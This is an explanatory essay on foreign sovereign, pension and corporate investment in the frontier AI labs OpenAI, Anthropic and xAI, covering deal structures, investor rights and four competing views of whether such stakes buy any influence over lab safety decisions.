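# Foreign investment in frontier AI labs: what SoftBank, sovereign and pension funds and Japanese banks get for their money

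## Who has invested in the frontier labs, and what rights an investment can carry

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The three that matter most here are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of the rocket maker SpaceX. The labs need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and much of that money has come from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding when it published its prospectus in October 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In November it became the first standalone frontier lab to sell shares on a stock exchange, raising $107.3 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. OpenAI, which does not plan to list before 2027,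 secured commitments of $122 billion in a single round early in 2026, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*.

Part of this money came from Japan, Singapore, the Gulf, Canada and South Korea. The people who manage it may have gained some say over what the labs build and how carefully they build it. Or they may have gained only financial exposure, which means they profit or lose depending on how the labs do but have no say in how the labs are run.

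The difference matters most to a middle power, a state such as Japan, Canada, Singapore or Norway that has enough wealth or industry to matter in AI but no frontier lab of its own. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus, as Mint reported, that AI could lead to new biological weapons, disrupt the international order and outgrow human understanding and control. Such harms would not stop at the American border, yet American executives and boards make the decisions that affect them, under American law. A middle power can regulate what companies sell on its territory and lobby Washington. Its funds and companies already own pieces of the labs, so ownership looks like another way to influence them. If it is not, the country has taken on the financial risk without getting a say. Some of that risk is already visible. On 20 November, as technology stocks fell across Asia, shares in SoftBank, OpenAI's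 largest Japanese backer, closed down 14.5% in Tokyo, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

### The main holdings from abroad

SoftBank Group, the Tokyo investment company run by Masayoshi Son, has invested far more in the frontier labs than any other foreign investor whose spending is known. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which it expected to bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13% (*Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It paid the last instalment on 1 October.

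Anthropic has more foreign backers, which invested over three rounds. For the $13 billion round of September 2025, Anthropic (2025) named two state funds, Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority, along with the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. GIC (2026) announced that it had led the next round, of $30 billion, with the investment firm Coatue. For the $65 billion round of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) named a longer list of investors, with the Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK hynix in a separate group of "strategic infrastructure partners". Darasha reported for the news site Zawya that the Qatari fund took part in all three rounds. When Anthropic went public, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) names one company from outside the United States among the seven, TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese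 chipmaker TSMC.

None of the three announcements gives the amount any individual fund paid. The figure for GIC comes from an anonymous source in a Bloomberg report, which The Business Times published as *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

| Investor | Country | Kind | Lab | Date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Group | Japan | private-sector company | OpenAI | Sept 2024 to Oct 2026 | $64.6bn, about 13% | SoftBank; CNA |
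| GIC | Singapore | sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic | Sept 2025, Feb and May 2026 | over $4.5bn, about 1% (anonymous source) | The Business Times |
| Temasek | Singapore | state investment company | Anthropic | May 2026 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic | Sept 2025, Feb and May 2026 | not stated | Darasha |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | state-linked technology investor | Anthropic | May 2026 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
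| Ontario Teachers' | Canada | pension fund | Anthropic | Sept 2025 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
| Brookfield | Canada | asset manager | Anthropic | May 2026 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
| Baillie Gifford | UK | asset manager | Anthropic | Sept 2025, May 2026 | not stated in the releases | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| NTTVC | Japan | venture fund linked to the telecoms group NTT | Anthropic | May 2026 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
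| Samsung | South Korea | supplier | Anthropic | May 2026 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
| SK hynix | South Korea | supplier | Anthropic | May 2026 | not stated in the release | Anthropic |
| TSMC Partners | Taiwan | chip supplier to the industry | Anthropic | Nov 2026 | part of a $26bn private sale | Zinner |

Anthropic's listing did not fill the gaps because the prospectus does not name shareholders who own less than 5% and are not selling, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explained. The only large holders Anthropic disclosed were Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, so every foreign investor in the table has less than 5% of Anthropic, whatever it paid.

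xAI has no row because nobody outside SpaceX owns shares in it any longer. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, so a foreign investor with an interest in that lab now has it, if at all, as a slice of SpaceX. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* reported that Musk would keep 85.1% of the votes there after the listing.

### How a funding round works

A private company raises money by selling new shares in rounds, customarily named Series A, Series B and so on. One or a few lead investors settle the price and terms with the company, and the others then sign largely the same documents, usually with little chance to change them. Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that acted for the lead investors in Anthropic's Series H in May 2026, listed specialists in licensing, data privacy and regulation on its team alongside the corporate lawyers (Gunderson Dettmer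 2026). A fund that wants an unusual right has the best chance of getting it when it leads. If it isn't leading, it can seek a side letter, a separate contract between the company and one investor. GIC led one Anthropic round and co-led another, so it has taken part in negotiating terms. Ontario Teachers' and the Qatari fund joined rounds that others led.

The price of a share depends on the company's valuation. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. SoftBank reported a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI's 2026 round. Adding the $122 billion in commitments gives the $852 billion post-money valuation that CNA reported. SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company (30 ÷ 852).

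SoftBank already owned about 11% of OpenAI, according to The Japan News' *SoftBank to Add $30 Billion Investment into OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was issuing new shares to several buyers at once, which shrank that stake to roughly 9.4% (11% × 730 ÷ 852, the ratio of OpenAI's valuations before and after the round), an effect called dilution. SoftBank's new $30 billion bought another 3.5%, bringing its total to the 13% or so that it published. The investment therefore raised SoftBank's stake by two percentage points from where it started, and without it the stake would have fallen below 10%. Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion to the same round. Newcomers seem to have got even less for their money in Anthropic's Series H, where all the investors, American and foreign, together put in $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion and bought less than 7%.

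SoftBank signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 February and paid in three tranches, or instalments, of $10 billion each in April, July and October. The timetable allowed earlier payment if OpenAI listed. An investor has some leverage until it pays the last tranche, but it can withhold the money only if the contract allows it. The only conditions SoftBank mentions are "customary closing conditions", the usual formalities before a deal completes. Suppliers have negotiated stricter ones. The American chipmaker AMD promised Anthropic up to $5 billion, which, according to Zinner, was to become available as Anthropic took delivery of AMD's chips and put them to use. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These deals show that a lab will accept conditions on its funding, though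 those on record so far concern chips and sales.

An investor can also buy shares from an existing shareholder, either privately or, in Anthropic's case since November, on Nasdaq. The lab receives none of that money and signs no contract with the buyer. A state fund that builds up a position this way gets only the rights that every holder of the same shares has.

### Shares, convertible notes and loans

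An investor can fund a company through equity, a convertible note or a loan, and the choice determines much of what the investor can later do.

Equity means shares. A shareholder owns part of the company, gains as it grows, and is paid last if it fails. Private rounds usually sell preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary (common) shares when a company is sold or wound up and often come with extra contractual rights. SoftBank's shares in OpenAI are preferred shares, and they convert automatically into common shares if OpenAI lists. The special rights attached to preferred shares normally end at that point, so investors can use them only before the listing. A company can also issue shares that carry a full claim on profits but no vote.

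Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $100 with a right to convert at $10 a share, and the shares later reach $30. The note is now worth ten shares, or $300. Accounting rules make the company record the extra $200 as a loss, although it has spent nothing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributed $72.4 billion of the net loss to the rising value of such notes and similar instruments. Until a note converts, its holder is a creditor with no shareholder's vote. After that, it has the rights of whatever class of share it receives. Amazon got part of its stake in Anthropic when notes from earlier investments converted at the listing.

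A plain loan repays the lender with interest but gives it no share of the borrower's gains. The lender's power comes from covenants, the promises a borrower makes in the loan contract, and from what it may seize or demand if the borrower breaks them. Interest can be added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. For example, Rijo describes $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom that would cover Anthropic's rent on chips, with 9% annual interest added to the debt. Banks can also lend to a separate company that owns a data centre, and these loans have their own rules on control.

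A bank that finances SoftBank has no seat, vote or covenant at OpenAI. SoftBank paid for much of its OpenAI stake with borrowed money, beginning with a bridge loan (short-term credit until longer-term funds arrive) of up to $40 billion. It drew $30 billion, repaid that by mid-September, and met the final OpenAI payment from bonds it had sold abroad. Observer describes two of its other loans. For one, of $25 billion, SoftBank pledged shares in Arm, the British chip designer. The lenders can demand cash if those shares fall, but they have no claim on the SoftBank parent company. The other, of $10 billion, is tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares. SoftBank guaranteed this loan and put up cash as collateral, but did not pledge the OpenAI shares themselves. A steep fall in OpenAI's value could force SoftBank to add collateral or repay early, but it would not give the lenders a stake in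 OpenAI.

SoftBank valued its OpenAI holding at $99.6 billion on 30 September, by which time it had invested $54.6 billion. The $45 billion gain is unrealised. SoftBank revalues the stake every quarter and books the change as profit or loss.

### What a stake can carry

The rights an investor may get, from weakest to strongest, are a return, information, a voice in meetings, a power of consent, and control of the board. Investing does not automatically bring the stronger ones.

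Some shareholders get only a financial return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its suppliers mostly hold shares with no general vote, and that holders of ordinary Nasdaq shares can vote but cannot outvote the founders, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. An unhappy shareholder can sell, but selling a listed share passes it to another investor and takes no money out of the company, so the threat of selling can put pressure on the company only through the share price. GIC plans to remain an investor after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

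Information rights entitle an investor by contract to accounts, budgets and similar documents that the public does not see. They matter much more in a private company such as OpenAI than in a listed one, which has to publish its accounts anyway. Standard clauses cover finances and would not normally entitle a pension fund to safety test results for an unreleased model or a report on an incident during training, the information a government would most want.

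A voice in meetings can mean a board observer, who attends and reads the board papers but does not vote, or a single director, who votes but can be outvoted. An observer can later become a director, as Randy Glein did at SpaceX in February 2026 after years as an observer, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. Investing more money does not guarantee a seat. Spark Capital, the only venture firm known to have a director at Anthropic, invested $75 million in 2023, when the company was small. Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, has invested $3 billion since the start of 2026 and has no known seat. That is one comparison at one company, but it fits the usual pattern, in which early investors get board seats and late ones get only shares. A director also owes duties to the company and cannot simply carry out the wishes of the fund that nominated her.

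A consent right lets investors block specified decisions, such as a sale of the company or the creation of shares that would rank ahead of their own. Preferred shareholders usually hold the right as a class and decide by majority, so a fund with a small part of the class cannot block a decision alone. These rights protect the value of the investment, but the law also allows an investor to negotiate one covering model releases or safety testing if the company agrees.

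Board control is the strongest right, because directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. At all three labs, someone else already has it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Musk controls SpaceX's. Reuters concluded, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that Anthropic had insulated itself from investor pressure so that it could pursue what it believes is best for humanity. An investor who wants the lab to be more careful might welcome this design, but it would still limit that investor's influence.

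Suppliers also have some power that is not on the ladder. Zinner points out that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them as pressure. Samsung and SK hynix may matter more to Anthropic as makers of scarce memory chips than as shareholders.

### The decisions an outsider might want to influence

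A right is worth having only if it applies to a decision that somebody cares about. Governments and critics repeatedly raise four such decisions when they discuss frontier labs.

The most drastic is a pause in training. A training run ties up a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and stopping one leaves them idle while the bills continue. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the twelve months after 30 September, and nearly all of its long-term commitments are for infrastructure and compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI needs). Competition also makes a pause harder. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve AI systems. On that reading, a shareholder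 would achieve little by persuading Anthropic alone and would need influence over OpenAI and the other labs too. SoftBank does not have investments across the labs in this way. Son told an audience in Tokyo in November that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank had already begun backing OpenAI.

Delaying the release of a finished model costs a lab less than halting research, but it loses sales immediately. Outsiders also have little time to influence the decision. The lab tests the model, looks at the results and sets a date, so an outsider who learns of a problem from the launch announcement is too late. To have influence, an outsider needs technical information in advance and someone inside the lab who is obliged to listen. At Anthropic that might be the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis,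 and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

Labs can also let independent evaluators examine models before release or work inside the company to see how it runs. A middle power might value this more than the other rights, since the evaluators' findings could inform its regulators without it having to run a lab. Anthropic also appears more willing to grant this right than the others. Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do. It is still unclear who would choose the evaluators and who would read their reports, and an investor could press the company on both questions.

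Choosing where to put compute is the lab decision closest to what investors already do. A state that hosts a large data centre gets jobs, tax revenue and leverage over the lab in a dispute, and its courts and police have authority over the building. When Anthropic announced its Series H, it listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's Colossus sites. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Building on that scale takes more capital than the labs want to put up alone, and a fund that helps pay for a data centre has reason to ask where it will be. In August 2026 Anthropic formed a partnership with GIC and Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian bank Macquarie, to build data centres.

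## Four views of what the money buys

GIC's partnership with Anthropic to build data centres fits several accounts of what a fund gets for its money. It may be a sign that GIC's wishes now count at Anthropic (the influence view). It may be only another asset that pays a return (the exposure view). Or GIC may now depend more on Anthropic's growth, and so have less reason than before to ask the company to slow down (the dependence view). People who write about AI and investment defend versions of all three. Some defend a fourth, that stakes bring little say over safety at present but could bring more if investors set conditions and acted together (the conditions view).

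### The influence view

The best evidence for this view is a Slack message that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sent his staff in July 2025, explaining why the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message. Amodei was defending a reversal, because Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. He had also written that year that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

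Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the Gulf had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that a lab without access to that money would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He described a "race to the bottom" in which the companies that drew closest to the region gained the most, so a lab that refused on its own would put itself at a disadvantage. He therefore proposed to accept investment that was "purely financial" and gave the investors no leverage. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* also reports his remark that it is difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

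He did not think financial terms would settle the matter. Investors who might contribute to later rounds would have "some soft power", he wrote, and Anthropic would find their other requests "a bit harder to resist". He also worried that the company might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. A fund can have this influence without votes, because if the lab expects to need more money and the fund has bought a small stake but not yet promised more, the lab's managers have to weigh each of the fund's requests against the chance of losing its next investment.

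Amodei's admission deserves weight because he was justifying the decision to his own employees and had good reason to play the danger down. But he was making a prediction. Qatar's sovereign fund did not join an Anthropic round until two months later, and he gave no example of a request that the company had found hard to refuse. Since listing in November 2026, Anthropic can also raise money on the public market, which it could not do when he wrote.

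Gulf investors have become regular backers of the labs. The Qatari fund has invested in successive Anthropic funding rounds. MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If one of these labs disappoints, MGX can put its next investment into a rival more easily than SoftBank, whose money is in OpenAI alone.

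Singapore's fund, GIC, has built a closer working relationship with Anthropic. Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investment group, said that GIC also helps the company with AI infrastructure, introductions to business executives and expansion abroad, according to UA.News' *GIC plans to retain Anthropic investment after IPO*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report. He mentioned nothing that Anthropic does in return, but investors who provide such services talk to management more often than a pension fund that only supplies money and reads the accounts.

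Some policy writers want governments to seek this kind of position. *Lead, Own, Share* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) proposes that democratic states use sovereign wealth funds to keep strategic influence over AI, with holdings that could range from minority stakes to majority control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a model in which companies build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and invite shareholders from all over the world, including foreign governments. Bostrom expects such a company to consider its owners' wishes apart from profit more than most companies do, because its products could change the owners' lives and countries. Under this model, even rival states would have some say in which products the company sold.

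Bostrom lists five further channels open to a foreign government: regulating AI products at home, suing in American courts if a public benefit corporation neglects its stated purpose, lobbying Washington, invoking any international agreement and, as a last resort, seizing data centres on its own soil. Only the lawsuit has much to do with being a shareholder, so shares may add little for a government that already has the other four.

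Money can also buy influence in Washington instead of at the lab. Saudi Arabia pledged in 2025 to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States and secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced servers, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The Commerce Department later licensed it to acquire up to 35,000. In return for its pledge, Saudi Arabia got access to hardware from the American government.

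If the influence view is right, labs should give repeat investors things that no legal document requires, such as early briefings, time with the chief executive or a data centre in the investor's country. These favours should be most common in the months before a funding round and become rarer once the lab can raise money from the public. A fund that looks likely to invest again should get more of them than an equally large shareholder that does not.

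### The exposure view

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, warned that private investors now have limited influence over the leading AI firms, at a meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

The argument starts from the fact that a company can separate voting power almost completely from ownership. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share that all earn profits but carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company had 900 one-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share. The owner of the 1,000-vote share would have about 53% of the votes (1,000 of 1,900) and a claim on about 0.1% of the profits. That owner could outvote all the other shareholders combined on every decision. The three labs use different legal means to keep outside investors from gaining control.

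Foreign investors face a further obstacle in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment for national security risk and can block a purchase or attach conditions. Bostrom, who wants foreigners to own shares in AI companies, notes that in the defence industry these conditions may cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. If a foreign investor asked for technical information about unreleased models, American security officials might well want to withhold it.

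People who think middle powers have influence over AI often attribute it to something other than shareholdings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but can still use their markets, regional weight or regulation to affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Anton Leicht, who writes on middle powers and AI, told Tom Reed in an interview that most countries without their own frontier models are heading for all of the risk and few of the benefits. He would pay for the economic transition with corporate income tax rather than equity stakes.

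Some governments may want only a share of the financial returns, without a say in how a lab is run. One option in Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* is for governments to take small non-voting stakes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), in labs that benefit from public computing power or contracts. The returns could go into a sovereign AI fund. For a country that fears losing wages and tax revenue to AI, a share of the profits is a kind of insurance, even if the country has no influence over the lab.

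If this view is right, investors should learn of a new model when the public does, labs should behave the same way whoever their shareholders are, and governments that want something from labs should still be passing laws to get it. This pattern would not be enough to confirm the view, though, because investors may have power they have not wanted to use. A lab may also have dropped a plan because it expected an investor to object, which outsiders would not see.

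### Exit, voice and real authority

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain how a shareholder without votes could still matter. Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if it needs what the leavers take with them. The Nigerian railway had puzzled Hirschman because it kept losing freight to lorries without improving. The state covered its losses, so managers did not much mind losing customers, and the customers most likely to complain had already gone.

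A fund that is unhappy with a private lab is in a similar position to those customers. Selling its shares to another investor takes no money from the lab, so the exit that could hurt the lab is refusing to join its next round. If other investors fill the gap at the same price, the lab's managers can ignore the refusal, as the railway's managers ignored their lost customers. The funds that care most about safety are also likely to refuse first, which would leave the shares, and any voice that comes with them, to funds that care less.

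Voice works only if somebody has a reason to listen. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A person may have the first without the second because they lack the information to use their right to decide.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite project. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his recommendation, so his choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. She accepts it because their interests partly agree. Her favourite project is worth B to her and his is worth αB, where α measures the agreement between them. As long as α is above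 zero, taking his advice is better for her than doing nothing. If his favourite would harm her, she ignores him.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about hierarchies inside organisations, but a lab's board can be treated as the superior and an outside fund as the subordinate. The fund's choice prevails when it knows the best answer and the board does not. Suppose the board has a 30% chance of knowing by itself where in Asia to build a data centre, and GIC has an 80% chance. GIC's choice would then prevail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), even with no vote. On whether an unreleased model is safe, the board might have an 80% chance of knowing and the fund 5%, so the fund's choice would prevail 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.05). The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases is probably real. A government could narrow it by having its own experts test models, so that its fund could tell the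 board something it did not know.

The model also implies that it may be hard to persuade a lab to slow down, because advice influences the lab only when both sides stand to gain. A fund that suggests a good site in Singapore easily meets that condition, but one that suggests delaying a profitable release may not, unless the board already has doubts.

### The dependence view

A fund's advice will therefore matter most on questions of money, customers and sites, where good advice helps a lab grow. People who hold the dependence view accept that investors have influence and worry about where it leads.

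Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the argument about capital as a whole. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that nobody can take back what the companies have already built, and that investors have priced the rest on the assumption that the labs will keep moving fast, so investors "will not let the companies slow down either". They think each investor is making a reasonable bet rather than acting out of greed, but that together the bets leave nobody able to stop.

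Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the United States take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with voting shares and equal board representation, so that it could block decisions that hurt its citizens. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) reply in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that even this much control would not solve the problem, because a government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it regulated that company strictly. It would therefore have a reason to remove rules, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not the use was sensible. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in shares.

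Their evidence comes from other industries. They write that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, while the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its own climate policy. They say much the same about American public pension funds, whose duty to earn returns outweighs any wish to steer companies in the public interest.

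The Norwegian comparison mixes the fund's investments, which are all outside Norway, with the state's oil income, which comes mostly from production in its own waters. Norway would be reluctant to hurt the oil industry even if the fund had never bought a share. The example therefore better supports the claim that small stakes fail to change companies than the claim that they capture governments. The effect on governments should depend on how much a country has at risk. Bloomberg's figures, as reported by UA.News, put GIC's Anthropic stake at about $15 billion at the listing price, roughly three times what GIC paid. Singapore has a large gain to protect but does not depend on it.

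SoftBank is a better fit because it has borrowed heavily against OpenAI's success. If a long pause at OpenAI frightened the market, it might hurt SoftBank more than OpenAI. An investor in that position has a strong interest in the lab's growth but a weak bargaining position in any dispute with it, since both sides know how badly the investor needs the shares to rise.

If the dependence view is right, we should see investors talk to labs about growth, new customers and faster construction, and stay quiet about testing. We should also see ministers from countries with large holdings promote the labs' products and regulate the labs lightly. The clearest counterexample would be a large shareholder that publicly asked for a slower release and accepted the loss. Sanders and Schneier's alternatives are for governments to tax AI companies and to build public models that compete with theirs. They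 point to Apertus, which Swiss universities developed on public supercomputers. It is far more transparent than the best commercial models but does not seriously compete with them on performance.

### The conditions view

Holders of this view largely agree that investors do little for safety now, and they treat that as a problem of organisation. Tomei, a researcher at the AI Objectives Institute, and his co-authors want due diligence, the checks that investors make before they put money in, to work alongside regulation. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, start from a standard formula for what a risky investment is worth to a particular investor:

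RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible outcomes and λ the investor's dislike of risk. If an investment has an expected return of $20 million and a spread of $30 million, an investor with a λ of 0.2 values it at $14 million, while one with a λ of 0.8 values it at minus $4 million and does not invest. Tomei and his co-authors think λ falls during hype, so investors fund ventures they would normally consider too dangerous. Standard disclosures about AI systems would help investors estimate the risk properly and let careful companies raise capital more cheaply.

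They acknowledge that E(X) is the investor's private return and leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. A lab could impose enormous risks on strangers and still be an excellent investment. Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, offers an answer in a Project Syndicate essay that Nepal News ran as *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026). He writes that sovereign funds, public pension systems and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion between them and own so much of the world economy that a disaster anywhere costs them money.

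Suppose, to use invented figures, that releasing a model early would add $100 billion to a lab's value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that destroyed $20 trillion elsewhere in the economy, an expected loss of $200 billion. A fund that owned 1% of the lab and 1% of everything else would expect to gain $1 billion and lose $2 billion, so it should want the lab to wait. An investor with 13% of the lab and nothing else would expect to gain $13 billion and lose nothing. By this reasoning, SoftBank, which has the largest foreign stake, has the least reason to want caution, while a widely diversified fund with a tiny stake has good reason to want it. But such a fund cannot make the lab wait by itself, so Friedman wants the funds to act together.

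He proposes a compact in which a founding group of funds would agree on a few measures, such as independent safety audits and human oversight of critical decisions, and require every asset manager that handles their money to report on them. A neutral non-profit would pool the reports and publish benchmarks. Companies in high-risk fields would need independent audits to get the members' capital. He compares the arrangement to the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers set up in 1971 to pool data on losses that none of them could price alone.

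Friedman says the compact raises no antitrust risk because its members would share data without coordinating their investment decisions. But he also says access to their capital would depend on meeting the standards. A joint refusal to fund a lab that fails an audit looks much like a coordinated decision, and that refusal is the part of the plan that would put pressure on the lab. If the funds only published benchmarks, they would face less legal risk but have much less effect.

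Friedman's main precedent is mixed too. In 1977 the American minister Leon Sullivan drew up principles on labour and civil rights for US companies operating in apartheid South Africa, and large investors adopted them. Ten years later he renounced them and called for a total boycott. In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice and decided that exit was necessary. Friedman also concedes that investor coalitions on climate failed, and blames this on pledges that seemed to cost the investors money. He thinks catastrophic AI risk is different because ignoring it would cost them more. That holds over the long run for a broadly diversified fund, but a fund manager who misses the gains on a rising AI stock has to explain it the same year.

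Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose account of today's capital belongs with the dependence view, see the same investors as part of the remedy. They would have funds put three questions to every lab they own:

- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

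A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number and either a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done so. Funds would publish which labs had answered, and later make independent supervision a condition of their investment. Rosenbacke and his co-authors would make stops binding only after a set number of labs had signed up, so that the first to agree did not fall behind the others. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

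Investors have begun to discuss AI governance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most of the roundtable participants worked on listed shares, so they could not invest in Anthropic until November and still cannot invest in OpenAI. A coalition of more than 60 investors managing over $11 trillion is pressing technology companies on ethics and human rights, according to ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*. But the largest US asset managers have no public framework for AI risk in their portfolios, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), although American public pension funds are more active.

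The conditions view predicts that investment contracts will release money only after an outside evaluation or audit, and that several funds will insist on the same terms. It also implies that a single fund asking alone will not get such a clause. Bostrom suggests a variant in which companies would reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. Governments would then have to agree to rules to get influence, instead of buying influence in the hope of writing the rules later.

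### Where the views part

The exposure view depends most directly on what the documents grant. It would be wrong if they gave a foreign fund a board seat, a power of consent over strategy or a right to technical information. If they grant none of these, the influence view can be right only in Amodei's version, where the influence is the soft power of a possible future investor.

That soft power depends on whether the lab could get the money elsewhere. The conditions view has the same weakness, since a lab can refuse a fund's terms if someone else will invest without them. The scale of American spending is discouraging for both views. Five US technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and no coalition of middle powers could match that, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. But a lab that needed money right away might still make some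 effort to keep a fund it could eventually replace.

The best test of the dependence view is what investors have done with their position. Requests for faster growth would support the view, and requests for more testing would count against it. If investors have asked for nothing, that fits several of the views, and it matters whether they were unable to act or did not want to.

Finally, a fund may be able to influence a lab but have no right to do so for its government's purposes. Sanders and Schneier think a fund's legal duty to earn returns for its beneficiaries will always push the public interest aside. Friedman, in the essay that Nepal News carried, thinks the same duty compels a fund to guard against catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin the returns. Both could be right about different requests. A middle power might want its fund to demand safety audits or a data centre in its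 home country. The fund could defend the demand for audits as protecting its investment, but it would struggle to defend the demand for a data centre that way.

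## What SoftBank's stake in OpenAI gives it

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is the best test of the exposure view because it is the largest known foreign investment in a frontier lab. When SoftBank announced its latest payment plan, it mentioned no seat on OpenAI's board, no veto and no right to technical information. OpenAI's directors must also disregard all shareholders' financial interests, including SoftBank's, when they make safety decisions. SoftBank did once attach a condition to a large sum, in 2025, when up to $20 billion depended on OpenAI changing how it divided its profits. OpenAI made the change before the deadline.

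### How SoftBank built the stake

When SoftBank first invested, OpenAI's business belonged to a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, which a non-profit controlled. Investors bought a capped claim on the subsidiary's profits rather than ordinary shares, and any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit.

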